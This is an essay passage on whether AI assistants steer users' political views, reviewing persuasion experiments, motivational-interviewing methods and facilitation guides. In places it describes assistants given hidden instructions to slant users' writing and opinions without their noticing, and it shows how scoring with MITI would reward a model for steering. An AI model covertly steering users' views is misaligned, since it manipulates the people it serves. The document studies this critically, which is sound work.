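*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) looked at models that had no instruction to persuade. In May and June 2024, when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the expected candidates, 695 registered US voters each discussed the two men with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned.

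| Leaning at the start | People | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 312 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 66 | 50 | 54.2 |
| Biden | 317 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Another 240 people wrote about the candidates without a model, to check whether putting political thoughts into words was enough to cause the change. People who had talked to a model moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further toward Biden than this group did, depending on the model. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The lead changed more than the average leaning did because a few people close to the middle switched sides. Sixteen of the 66 undecided participants moved to Biden, and two moved to Trump.

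After the conversations, 58 Trump supporters were less supportive of him and 15 were more supportive. Some of the 15 complained that the model sounded like a Democrat. The model that favoured Biden most strongly had the least effect on Trump supporters. An obvious slant may be easier to resist than a mild one, which would fit with few people noticing the slanted writing suggestions.

Potter and colleagues told the models to lead the discussion and to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, though not to persuade. The models also had to keep this instruction secret. Ordinary assistants don't have instructions like these, and developers now generally want theirs to keep political opinions to themselves unless asked. The experiment is therefore evidence about chatbots that volunteer opinions, and we can't infer from it what happens when a chatbot tries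 not to.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing ordinary behaviour. The researchers asked 1,523 US participants about one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For most proposals, the participant had three minutes to discuss it with a model before choosing "support" or "oppose". The researchers had already tested 43 models, and they picked the ones that leaned furthest left or right on each topic. They instructed the model either to argue for its side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

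Nearly all of the effect came from instructing models to argue for a side. Models that did so had an effect about 10.6 percentage points larger than models that behaved naturally. The estimated effect of the models that behaved naturally was essentially zero (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The average effect across both kinds of conversation was 3.5 points, but this is misleading because it comes from the models instructed to argue.

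This is good evidence that people don't automatically shift toward a model's political leaning after talking to it for a few minutes. The estimate may be slightly too low, since it includes 391 cases in which the participant had a chat window but never typed anything. A more important limitation for studying articulation is that participants could only support or oppose a proposal. Someone who strongly opposed the apartment block because of the lorries, and now mildly opposes it because of the consultation, would count as unchanged.

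### Why writing with an assistant changes people's views

One of several proposed explanations is that people come to believe what they have written. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an observer would (*self-perception*). They may also feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and adjust their opinion to match (*cognitive dissonance*). Either would fit the choice blindness experiments, in which people who explained a false answer and accepted it as their own shifted their views further than people who only acknowledged it.

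Another explanation is *salience*, meaning that the assistant's suggestions change which considerations come to mind. This can happen even if the person uses none of the assistant's words. The explanation applies Zaller's account of survey answers to writing.

People might also accept suggestions to save effort. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The assistant moved the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. So convenience probably explains part of the change in the text, though people chose their own pace and the quick writers may have differed in other ways. It doesn't explain the change in the survey, which had no suggestions to accept.

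Finally, the assistant may have told people something new. Reading alone can change attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some of which included an AI summary that took a side. People who read a summary moved toward its position, and the effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page. But new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the list of arguments about standardised testing worked less well than the autocomplete suggestions.

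The extra effect of autocomplete doesn't prove that people were persuaded by their own writing. The suggestions may have worked better because they kept appearing and fitted the sentence the person was working on, whereas the list appeared only once, before the essay. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions counts against the simplest version of the self-perception account, since these people typed every word themselves. It doesn't rule the account out, because the suggestions might have influenced what they typed.

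Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to separate these mechanisms. Salience seems to fit the results best, since it can explain why people's views shifted even when they accepted no suggestions, and why a warning didn't help. But the mechanisms could easily work together. An experiment could separate them by showing everyone the same suggestions and disabling the accept key for half of the participants. If both groups' views shifted equally, having the assistant's words in one's own text would not matter much.

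If people are mainly influenced by text they have accepted, an assistant could avoid most steering by letting users write the important sentences themselves. If salience is the main cause, that isn't enough, because the question "Is it the traffic?" could shift the apartment-block user's view even if they say no and write the whole letter without mentioning traffic.

### Assistants that nobody made biased

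The strongest results come from assistants that researchers deliberately slanted, so they may not apply to ordinary assistants. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to find out what was possible, and they had to insert their instruction twice to keep GPT-3 from following the user. An ordinary assistant would probably have gone along with the user more often. It might have amplified some people's views, but it would not have moved everyone toward one side.

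The objection is right about directional bias. The effects in these experiments are not estimates of what ChatGPT or Claude does to its users by default, and the null result from Aldahoul and colleagues is a good reason to expect a smaller effect. But the experiments still show what a company, government or campaign could achieve by slanting an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues slanted theirs with only a couple of short hidden instructions, and most of their participants did not notice.

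An ordinary assistant could also resemble the slanted ones without having any overall leaning. Suppose it asks one resident about traffic and another about the consultation. Each resident then gets follow-up questions, facts and phrases that all point in one direction, much as participants did in the experiments. Across thousands of users the assistant may show no bias, even though many of them leave with a complaint that depends on its first question. No experiment has tested this directly.

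The participants also differed from people with unformed views, since they mostly wrote about familiar issues and many already had an opinion. Self-perception theory predicts larger effects on people with weak attitudes, because they have fewer other cues to what they think. In the study by Potter and colleagues, voters who started out undecided moved by 4.2 points and Trump supporters by 2.5. This fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because a person can be undecided after weighing both candidates carefully.

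For ordinary assistants, the evidence is stronger for changes in text than for changes in belief. The models that edited the students' essays weren't told to take a side, and the comparison with the students' own revisions doesn't depend on who chose to use AI. But we don't know whether the students would have accepted those edits, or changed their minds about self-driving cars after reading them. The models were also small and mostly from 2025, and newer ones may be better at following an instruction to fix only the grammar.

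Researchers know even less about how long the effects last. The writing experiments measured attitudes soon after the task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which GPT-4 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and the drop in belief lasted for over two months. But those people heard a direct case against a specific belief, so the result may not apply to people who absorb a slant while writing.

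Repeated use could make the effect stronger, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions. It is unclear from the published experiments which happens, because each participant used the assistant only once or for a few short conversations. Even a temporary shift may do harm when a resident writes to the council, because the council will read the letter even if the resident has since changed their mind.

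## Asking questions and reflecting answers

If suggestions can shift people's views even when they accept none of them, an assistant's questions may matter as much as its drafts. Counsellors have thought about this problem for decades, particularly those who practise *motivational interviewing*. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It has clearly defined listening skills, and researchers have studied how those skills affect what clients say. But it aims to move people toward a particular change, so an assistant that helps users articulate their own views should borrow only part of it.

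### The listening skills

An *open question* invites more than a yes or no. An *affirmation* names something good about the client, such as an effort they have made. A *reflection* is a statement that restates what the client said. *Simple* reflections stay close to the client's meaning, while *complex* ones add a meaning or emphasis that the counsellor has inferred. A *summary* brings together several things the client has said.

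An assistant could use any of these skills to answer the apartment-block message, which ended "It's like nobody asked us."

| Skill | Leading version | Less leading version |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What worries you most about the extra traffic?" | "When did it first feel wrong, and what had you just seen or heard?" |
| Affirmation | "It's great that you're standing up for the school." | "You've been careful to say what you're not objecting to." |
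| Simple reflection | "Nobody asked you." | "It feels as though nobody asked you." |
| Complex reflection | "You feel the council has shut parents out." | "I'm guessing here, but is it partly how they decided this, or more the building itself?" |
| Summary | "So there's a new block by the school, it feels wrong, and nobody asked you." | "So something about the block feels wrong, you're not against housing, and it's like nobody asked you. What's missing?" |

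The leading question about traffic is open, since the user can't answer it with a yes or no, but it still sets the topic. The alternative prompts the user to go back over an experience, much as the interviewers did in the study by Petitmengin and colleagues, where people became better at noticing when their choices had been swapped.

Affirmations need care because praising a user's position encourages them to keep holding it. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (MITI; Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a guide for scoring counsellors, counts an affirmation only if it is about the client's strengths, efforts, intentions or worth, so "Way to go!" does not count. An assistant can affirm the effort a user puts into thinking through a question without affirming their answer. Even the less leading affirmation in the table could nudge the user toward sounding moderate,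 so assistants should probably use affirmations sparingly.

Even a simple reflection can change what the user meant. "Nobody asked you" drops the user's hedge and turns a feeling into an accusation. The leading summary uses almost only the user's own words, but it steers the user by leaving out "I'm not against housing".

Complex reflections are the most useful of these skills for helping people articulate their views, and the riskiest. In one example from the manual, a client complains that her mother wants to be independent but phones four times a day with trivial questions, then gets angry at advice. The counsellor replies, "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants." The client hasn't said this, but it may be what she meant. Moyers and colleagues also give the same sentence as a question ("Are you having a hard time…?"), which raters code differently. The question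 is usually better for an assistant. A user has to contradict the assistant to reject a statement, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people often let a wrong account of their views stand. Offering two guesses, as in the table, also makes it easier for the user to say that neither is right.

### Change talk

Motivational interviewing divides what clients say into *change talk*, which favours the change, and *sustain talk*, which favours staying the same. If the goal is to stop smoking, "I want to be a good example for my children" is change talk. The counsellor asks for more change talk, reflects it and includes it in summaries, but responds to sustain talk respectfully without encouraging it. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009), the method's founders write that clients "are literally talking themselves into change". This resembles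 one explanation of the co-writing experiments, that people come to believe what they have written.

Miller and Rollnick say that the method isn't trickery, because it draws out reasons the client already has and can't create motivation where there is none. They also say that the change must be in the client's own interest, so it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product or to get someone's consent to take part in research.

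This defence works fairly well for a smoker whose health is at stake, but not for the apartment block, because an assistant shouldn't decide which outcome is in the user's interest. The user may also have sincere reasons on both sides. An assistant that draws out only the objections would be choosing the direction itself, even though the reasons are the user's own.

### How MITI rewards steering

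Raters using MITI normally listen to a random 20-minute part of a session. Somebody tells them beforehand what change the counsellor is aiming for. They count behaviours such as questions and reflections, and also give four overall scores from 1 to 5, which the manual combines into two averages:

- Technical score = (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2
- Relational score = (partnership + empathy) / 2

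To score a 5 on cultivating change talk, the counsellor must consistently try to increase the "depth, strength, or momentum" of the client's language in favour of change. A 5 on softening sustain talk requires the same effort to weaken the client's language against change. The manual lists giving both sides equal time as an example of a 3 on the first scale, and a counsellor who fully draws out both sides should score low on the second.

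Suppose a developer scores two assistants on conversations about the apartment block and enters "object to the block" as the goal. The first assistant is an excellent listener and explores both sides equally. The second listens slightly less well, but encourages every objection and doesn't follow up on the user's other points. This example is invented but follows the manual's descriptions.

| | Even-handed assistant | Steering assistant |
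|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 3 | 5 |
| Softening sustain talk | 1 | 5 |
| Partnership | 5 | 4 |
| Empathy | 5 | 4 |
| Technical score | 2 | 5 |
| Relational score | 5 | 4 |
| Average of all four | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The steering assistant's overall average is a full point higher, so training a model on that average would reward it for steering users toward whatever goal the developer had entered. If the goal were "support the block", the same training would reward the model for drawing out the opposite reasons.

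Making the goal "reach a decision" might avoid this. Moyers and colleagues explain that change talk would then mean statements such as "I need to make a decision", while reasons for either side wouldn't count. They left this option out of MITI because nobody had tested whether raters could score it reliably. Such a goal would also push users who don't have a position to settle on one.

### What carries over to articulation

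Moyers and colleagues say their manual is of limited value when the counsellor doesn't want to influence the client toward any goal. They say the partnership and empathy scores remain useful, as do the counts of questions, reflections, and behaviours that fit or conflict with the method. The behaviours that fit are affirming, seeking collaboration and emphasising the client's autonomy, while those that conflict are confronting and persuading. Persuading includes giving biased information without making clear that the client is free to disregard it.

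Partnership is well suited to helping users articulate their views. Counsellors score highly on it if they negotiate what to talk about and treat the client as the expert, and an assistant could do both by asking "Is that the part you want to work on?"

Empathy is harder to rate. A counsellor earns a 4 by understanding the client accurately while mostly staying with what the client has explicitly said. To earn a 5, the counsellor must also understand what the client means but has not said. When a view is still forming, a rater has little to check such an inference against. A rater may give "You feel shut out of the decision" a 5 because it sounds perceptive, even though the user was mainly thinking about the lorries.

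The manual also suggests targets for two ratios, but neither should be applied to assistants. It rates a counsellor "good" if at least 50% of their reflections are complex and they make two reflections for every question, and "fair" if the figures are 40% and one. Suppose an assistant makes four simple reflections and four complex ones, and asks two questions. It is good on both measures, because half of its reflections are complex and it makes four per question. If it rephrased three of the complex reflections as questions, users would find its guesses easier to reject, but its ratings would fall. Only 20% of its reflections would be complex, which is below fair, and it would make one reflection per question, which is only fair.

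### Equipoise

*Equipoise* is a counsellor's deliberate choice not to favour any outcome of the client's decision. A counsellor can have a private opinion and still choose equipoise. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012), Miller distinguishes it from *equanimity*, a general calm and balance that counsellors should have even when they are encouraging a change.

Miller's clearest case for neutrality is a person deciding whether to have children. At the other extreme, he would try to steer a man away from injecting a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine. For cases in between, he borrows a test from Theresa Moyers, who helped write MITI. The test is whether a waitress who works ten hours a day, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, would accept the counsellor having no opinion. She would probably be angry if the counsellor stayed neutral with a drunk driver.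 For the apartment block, she would have more reason to complain if the counsellor took a side.

Miller thinks neutrality has to be a conscious choice because counsellors can favour one side without realising it. He recommends giving balanced attention to both sides in questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. He prefers to use a *decisional balance*, in which the client goes through the pros and cons of each option and the counsellor explores them equally.

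Miller and several colleagues disagreed at a 2010 conference about whether this is still motivational interviewing. Miller provisionally said no, because the counsellor isn't moving toward a particular change. In *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories*, Rosengren (2012) replied that the method's published definitions had never required the counsellor to have a specific goal. He thought that helping a client resolve mixed feelings could be enough direction. He suggested treating a session's resemblance to motivational interviewing as a matter of degree, with one dimension running from equipoise to directionality.

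Rosengren seems right about the definitions he quotes, but Miller's narrower use is clearer for anyone building an assistant. If developers call neutral listening "motivational interviewing", they are more likely to score it with MITI and conclude that the listening is bad. Miller thought the name mattered much less than knowing what to do.

Miller also admitted that neutrality is hard to verify. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (2012), he takes up a question from another panellist, Allan Zuckoff, about how you know whether you have succeeded in avoiding steering. The test can't be whether the client remains undecided, since that isn't necessarily a good outcome. Miller had no measure to offer, though the independence standard partly answers the question.

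### What happens when people explore both sides

Trials of the decisional balance give good reason not to use it to promote change. In 2006, Carey and colleagues reported a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students. Motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but students who also completed a decisional balance did no better than the control group. The exercise seems to have reminded them what they liked about drinking. In an earlier trial by Collins and Carey with 131 students, a decisional balance alone had no effect on drinking.

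Sellman and colleagues compared motivational interviewing with non-directive counselling for alcohol dependence in New Zealand. Six months later, clients given motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking, while those given non-directive counselling did no better than those given only the usual treatment. The two approaches share most of their listening skills, so the difference probably came from the counsellors' selective attention to change talk.

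Neutral listening counted as a failure in these trials because it didn't change people's drinking. For an assistant that is trying not to steer, having no effect on the direction of a decision would be a success. But we can't tell from the trials whether people were satisfied with their decisions or felt the decisions were their own, which is what matters most when a counsellor chooses equipoise.

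Exploring both sides equally may not be neutral. In four experiments published in 2012, Nenkov and Gollwitzer asked people to consider the positive and negative consequences of pursuing a personal goal. Undecided people became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided to pursue it became more committed. Nenkov and Gollwitzer thought the second group were defending their decision.

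If the same thing happens with political views, a balanced list of pros and cons could weaken the views of undecided users and strengthen those of users who have made up their minds. It may not, since personal goals differ from opinions about a building, but the possibility is a good reason not to answer the apartment-block user's first message by asking for the block's advantages. The assistant could first help the user work out what feels wrong, then ask whether they see anything in the block's favor. If the user says no, the assistant doesn't need to keep asking until there are as many pros as cons.

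### Selective reflection

Miller and Rollnick point out that clients usually say much more than the counsellor does, so the counsellor has to choose what to reflect, what to ask more about and what to include in a summary.

Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, thought the client alone should set the direction and opposed rewarding some kinds of client statement over others. In 1966, his former student Charles Truax published an analysis of recordings from one of Rogers's long therapy cases. Truax looked at nine classes of client behaviour, such as expressing insight. Rogers responded differently to five of them, for example by being warmer or more empathic, and four of those five increased during the therapy. According to Miller, Rogers was unaware of doing this and denied it.

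This is only one case, and a client whose therapy is going well might express more insight whatever the therapist does, so it is weak evidence that Rogers's responses caused the increase. It is stronger evidence that a skilled therapist who sincerely wants to avoid directing a client can still respond selectively. A language model's own account of its neutrality deserves at least as much doubt as a therapist's.

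As an example of selection in a conversation with an assistant, suppose the apartment-block user has now mentioned ten points, five on each side.

| Against the block | For the block |
|---|---|
| Lorries use the school entrance *(reflected)* | A colleague can't find a flat *(reflected)* |
| They learned about it from a sign *(reflected)* | The town is short of homes |
| It is taller than anything nearby *(reflected)* | The site has been empty for years |
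| It will shade the playground *(reflected)* | New families would help keep the school open |
| The developer left its last site unfinished | The ground floor will have a doctor's surgery |

The assistant reflects four points against the block and one in favour, then writes this summary:

> The lorries use the school entrance. You only heard about the block from a sign. The block is taller than anything nearby and will shade the playground. You also have a colleague who can't find a flat.

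Every sentence in the summary accurately reports something the user said, but the user was split 5 to 5 and the summary is split 4 to 1. The problem is what the assistant left out, so checking each sentence against the conversation wouldn't reveal it.

The imbalance can also grow. Suppose the user responds to each reflection by adding one more sentence on the same point. They have now said nine things against the block and six in favour, so 60% of their statements are against it. If the assistant later summarises the whole conversation in proportion, the summary will still lean against the block, partly because of what the assistant chose to reflect earlier.

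A single lopsided summary doesn't prove that the assistant has a lean. There are 252 ways to pick five points from ten, with five on each side, and 52 of them give a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. An assistant that picked at random would therefore produce a split of 4 to 1 or more about 21% of the time. A tester would need many conversations to tell a consistent lean from chance, though even a random choice can move a user's view.

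The simplest way for the assistant to avoid leaving out a user's points is to keep a list of everything the user has raised and compare each summary with it. If the list is too long to repeat, the assistant can say "you also mentioned four other things in favour" and offer to go through them. It should also ask which points matter most, because counting them treats them as equal, and a user may care more about one point, such as a playground, than about all the others combined.

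A summary should reflect the proportion of points the user made on each side, rather than include an equal number from each. If the user made eight points against the block and two in favour, a summary with two from each side would make them seem evenly split. A counsellor using a decisional balance would try to explore both sides equally, but an assistant helping someone write down a view should keep the weight the person gave each side.

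### How language models score

Language models do well on MITI. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), researchers at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru tested ten models on 96 written transcripts, then tested the best three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and the smaller open model Gemma 3) on 34 recorded sessions between a psychiatrist and real patients. The models rewrote the counsellor's lines one at a time, while the patients' lines stayed the same.

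Most of the ten models reached at least the "fair" level on every main measure. On the real sessions, all three did better than the psychiatrist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34. (The psychiatrist had been speaking live, and did about as well as the best models when she had unlimited time to write replies.)

| Real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reflections that were complex | 39% | 96–99% |
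| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27–46 |

Jha and colleagues say the models' lead may partly be a measurement artefact. "Yeah" is sometimes the most natural and helpful reply, but it adds nothing to a MITI score, while a complex reflection always counts. They also call the models' share of complex reflections unnaturally high.

That share is the most worrying result for helping users articulate their views. In one session, a patient whose father drank heavily said that he never smoked or drank before he graduated and was "more into sports". The psychiatrist said "Okay." All three models told the patient that he had made a deliberate choice, and two of them contrasted it with his father's drinking. They may have been right, since the patient had just indicated that he didn't want to drink like his father, but he might also have simply liked sports.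 A user trying to work out what they think could easily adopt a tidy story like this because it sounds good.

The prompt may have caused much of this. Jha and colleagues told the models that reflections should "add something to the discussion" and that summaries should be selective to highlight change talk. They mention a similar study in which only 24 to 31% of the reflections from three Chinese models were complex. So the high share isn't inevitable, and a prompt that asks a model to stay close to the user's words might reduce it.

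On the written transcripts, the models did worst at balancing reflections and questions. Only two of the ten typically made more than two reflections per question. Apart from Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also rarely affirmed the client, emphasised autonomy or sought collaboration. Emphasising autonomy and seeking collaboration would be especially useful for helping users articulate their views, because they give the user a chance to redirect the conversation.

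Because the patients' lines were fixed, no patient could say "no, it wasn't like that," so the test couldn't show what happens when a reflection is wrong. Jha and colleagues cite a study of live conversations in which GPT-4o talked with actors for 45 minutes and averaged only 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score. GPT-4o is old and had a simpler prompt, so current models would probably do better.

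*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used full conversations, but with simulated smokers. Zhu and colleagues built two counsellors on GPT-5.2 that followed motivational interviewing and a third that was deliberately confrontational. The first two made fewer reflections than they asked questions, though 86 to 96% of their reflections were complex. Zhu and colleagues conclude that MITI scores alone can't show whether a counsellor is using the right skill at the right time.

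They therefore added a test of progress, a score that rises with each statement the simulated smoker makes in favour of quitting and falls with each statement against it. The score must reach 3 before the conversation can enter its final stage. This makes sense for smoking, but a counsellor who drew out both sides equally would keep the score near zero and never reach that stage. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) similarly treats it as a success when a system often asks questions that elicit change talk (statements in favour of changing). A developer who borrows prompts, training conversations or tests from this research will probably also borrow its aim of moving people towards a particular choice.

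### Models that ask about preferences

Another line of research has models ask questions to find out what people want, without trying to change it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced a framework for this called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A model asks the user questions in ordinary language and uses the answers to predict the user's judgments about new cases. The tasks included recommending articles and deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GATE was sometimes more accurate than having users write a prompt or label examples, and it sometimes took them less effort. Users also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

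Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could explicitly track their uncertainty. Handa and colleagues did this in 2024 by having a statistical model choose the most informative question and a language model put it into words. The same year, Andukuri and colleagues trained a model, STaR-GATE, to ask better questions, and its final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, its users were simulated from written profiles, so their preferences existed before the conversation began.

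Predicting preferences is a poor test of whether an assistant has avoided steering. Suppose an assistant asks the apartment-block user three questions about traffic, then predicts that they will prefer a letter about traffic. The prediction may be correct because the questions made the user think about traffic. GATE's accuracy measure can't distinguish learning what someone thinks from changing it, and the new considerations that users reported could be a sign of either.

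One of GATE's methods is to ask about specific test cases, which is useful here. An assistant could ask, "Suppose the council had held a proper hearing and then approved exactly the same building. Would it still feel wrong?" A yes would suggest that the problem is at least partly the building, and a no would suggest that it is mostly the process. The question still introduces the idea of a hearing, so the assistant should also ask about the reverse case, in which nobody asked the residents but the user liked the building.

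## Introducing facts, other arguments and the assistant's opinion

Questions and reflections draw only on what the user already knows or can work out. When the assistant has relevant information that the user lacks, it has to decide whether to mention it. People who run public discussions face the same choice and have fairly strict rules about it.

### What facilitators learn to do

*Deliberation* is structured discussion in which people weigh the options on a public question. A facilitator, or moderator, runs the discussion without taking part in it. In a *deliberative poll*, for example, members of the public read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts, and fill in a confidential questionnaire at the end.

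In *Effective Facilitation for Deliberation*, Carcasson (2014) tells student facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves and not to act as experts, even on subjects they know well. They should avoid saying "good point!", though they may praise a good question. When they paraphrase, they should make it easy for the speaker to correct them. The Open University also advises facilitators to be wary of compliments, because people almost inevitably give them selectively. It warns them against adding their own opinions to improve somebody's argument. An assistant that drafts letters could easily do this in every paragraph.

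Facilitators sometimes introduce missing views. Carcasson describes a devil's advocate style, in which the facilitator presents views that nobody in the room has expressed. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, from a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has a gentler method. If nobody is arguing against a proposal, the facilitator asks, "what do the people against it say?" The participants then supply the argument, so the facilitator doesn't choose it.

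The guide is stricter about facts. Facilitators may not introduce information from outside the briefing materials, and they must never tell a participant "This is false", because a facilitator who corrects someone has joined the discussion as a participant. They can ask what the others think, point to the relevant page of the materials, or suggest asking the experts about the claim.

This rule works in a deliberative poll because other people can correct errors. An assistant talking to one user has no panel of experts or other participants, so if it follows the rule, the error will probably go uncorrected. The rules about opinions and compliments apply much better to assistants. The devil's advocate role is awkward because a conversation with one person is nearly always one-sided. An assistant that adopted the role whenever a view was missing would argue with almost everyone.

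### How much a facilitator's opinion matters

Moderators often don't realise how much power they have over a discussion, according to NAAEE's *The Skillful Moderator*, a guide from an environmental education association. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measured some of that power. They studied 107 students on a Yale politics course who did not know they were in an experiment. The students discussed two decisions about their own coursework in groups of four to six, then voted by secret ballot. The results were binding on the whole class.

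Each group's moderator read out three scripted statements during each discussion. The researchers decided at random whether the statements were neutral or argued for one of the options. Moderators who took a side could also nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to persuade anyone.

In the first discussion, 17% of students with a neutral moderator voted to write a long final paper. Support was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator favoured it. In the second, moderators who argued for a cumulative final exam reduced support for the more popular alternative by about 20 percentage points. Moderators who backed the popular option had smaller and less certain effects, partly because most students already supported it.

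These are large effects for such a limited intervention, given that the moderators said the script made them feel paralysed. But the scripts combined an opinion with an argument, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Students may also defer to a graduate student more than an adult would to a chatbot. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators had more influence when participants thought of them as experts. Many users probably think of an assistant as knowledgeable, so its opinion could carry similar weight.

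Moderators who keep their views to themselves seem to have less effect. Spada and Vreeland describe a study by Farrar and colleagues that compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed an opinion, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views. Still, a rule that favours neither side can affect the result. In the first Yale discussion, support for the less popular option was about 17 points higher in groups where everyone had to be given a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. The rule had no clear effect in the second discussion.

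### AI assistants in political discussion

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built an assistant meant to suggest wording without adding facts or arguments. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 people who disagreed about US gun laws for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3 helped one person. On every other turn, it offered three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

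People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to political opponents, and about 6 points more willing when the conversation was long enough for four suggestions. Views on gun policy changed no more than they did in chats without the assistant. The benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

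This is good evidence that an assistant can change how people express a disagreement without changing their opinions. However, the reworded messages contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Argyle and colleagues checked that the messages stayed on the same topics, but this wouldn't detect a firm objection becoming a mild one. Some softening is useful in a chat with an opponent, but in a letter to the council it could understate how strongly the resident objects.

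In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot whose job is closer to helping people articulate their views. The 1,173 US participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They then spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing answers to fixed questions about their view, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards they discussed the policy in groups of three.

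The researchers instructed the chatbot to help users state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how someone might disagree. It could introduce one competing consideration, but not a series of objections. It was not supposed to praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make it less extreme.

Groups that had used the chatbot later had better discussions, as scored by a language model for qualities such as justification and respect. The table shows what happened to their opinions.

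| | Chatbot | Fixed questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the group discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the group discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues accept that the early changes could reflect either careful thought or steering. They take the last row as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, since everyone had changed by about the same amount in the end. That is reassuring if the chatbot is preparing people for a group discussion. But someone writing to the council usually has no discussion afterwards, so the first two rows matter more for them. Even with strict instructions to be neutral, the chatbot roughly doubled the share of people who switched category compared with the video.

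In two experiments with 5,000 participants, the Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* tested a Socratic chatbot that asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. In the first, on a gun regulation based on mental health, people with extreme positions who used it became more moderate than those who reflected in writing or used a chatbot that helped with their emotions or grammar. The second compared the Socratic chatbot with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects had partly faded after a month. Participants felt about as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as with the alternatives.

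Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University have built CivicChats, a chatbot that lets voters choose the kind of help they want with a ballot measure. In question mode it explains the measure, in argument mode it presents strong arguments against the user's position, and in reflection mode it asks what values lie behind the user's reaction and what would change their mind. The team scores conversations with its own rubrics and prioritizes balance in question mode. In the other modes the chatbot may push back, but it should be open about disagreeing and avoid leading language. A study of whether CivicChats helps voters is under way, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*.

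Letting people choose argument mode makes the persuasion open, so it isn't steering in the sense used here. But users who don't know there is a serious argument against their view may see no reason to choose that mode.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, writes a statement for a whole group. Each member gives an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible statements. The system predicts how each member would rank them and picks one by simulating an election. Members then criticise the statement and the model revises it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

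A reply in Communications of the ACM argues that this shouldn't count as deliberation because participants don't interact with each other, and that maximising agreement neglects the conflicting ideas that deliberation ought to explore. *Beyond Moderation*, another Stanford working paper, partly addresses this criticism by having people vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later paper on the Habermas Machine, says its fairness to every participant still needs to be assessed.

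An assistant helping one person could usefully copy the step in which people criticise a draft, but it shouldn't aim for a statement the whole town could approve, because that would no longer express one resident's complaint.

### Better reasoning or flattening?

The Stanford participants may have become more moderate because they thought more carefully, or because the chatbot pulled them toward the middle.

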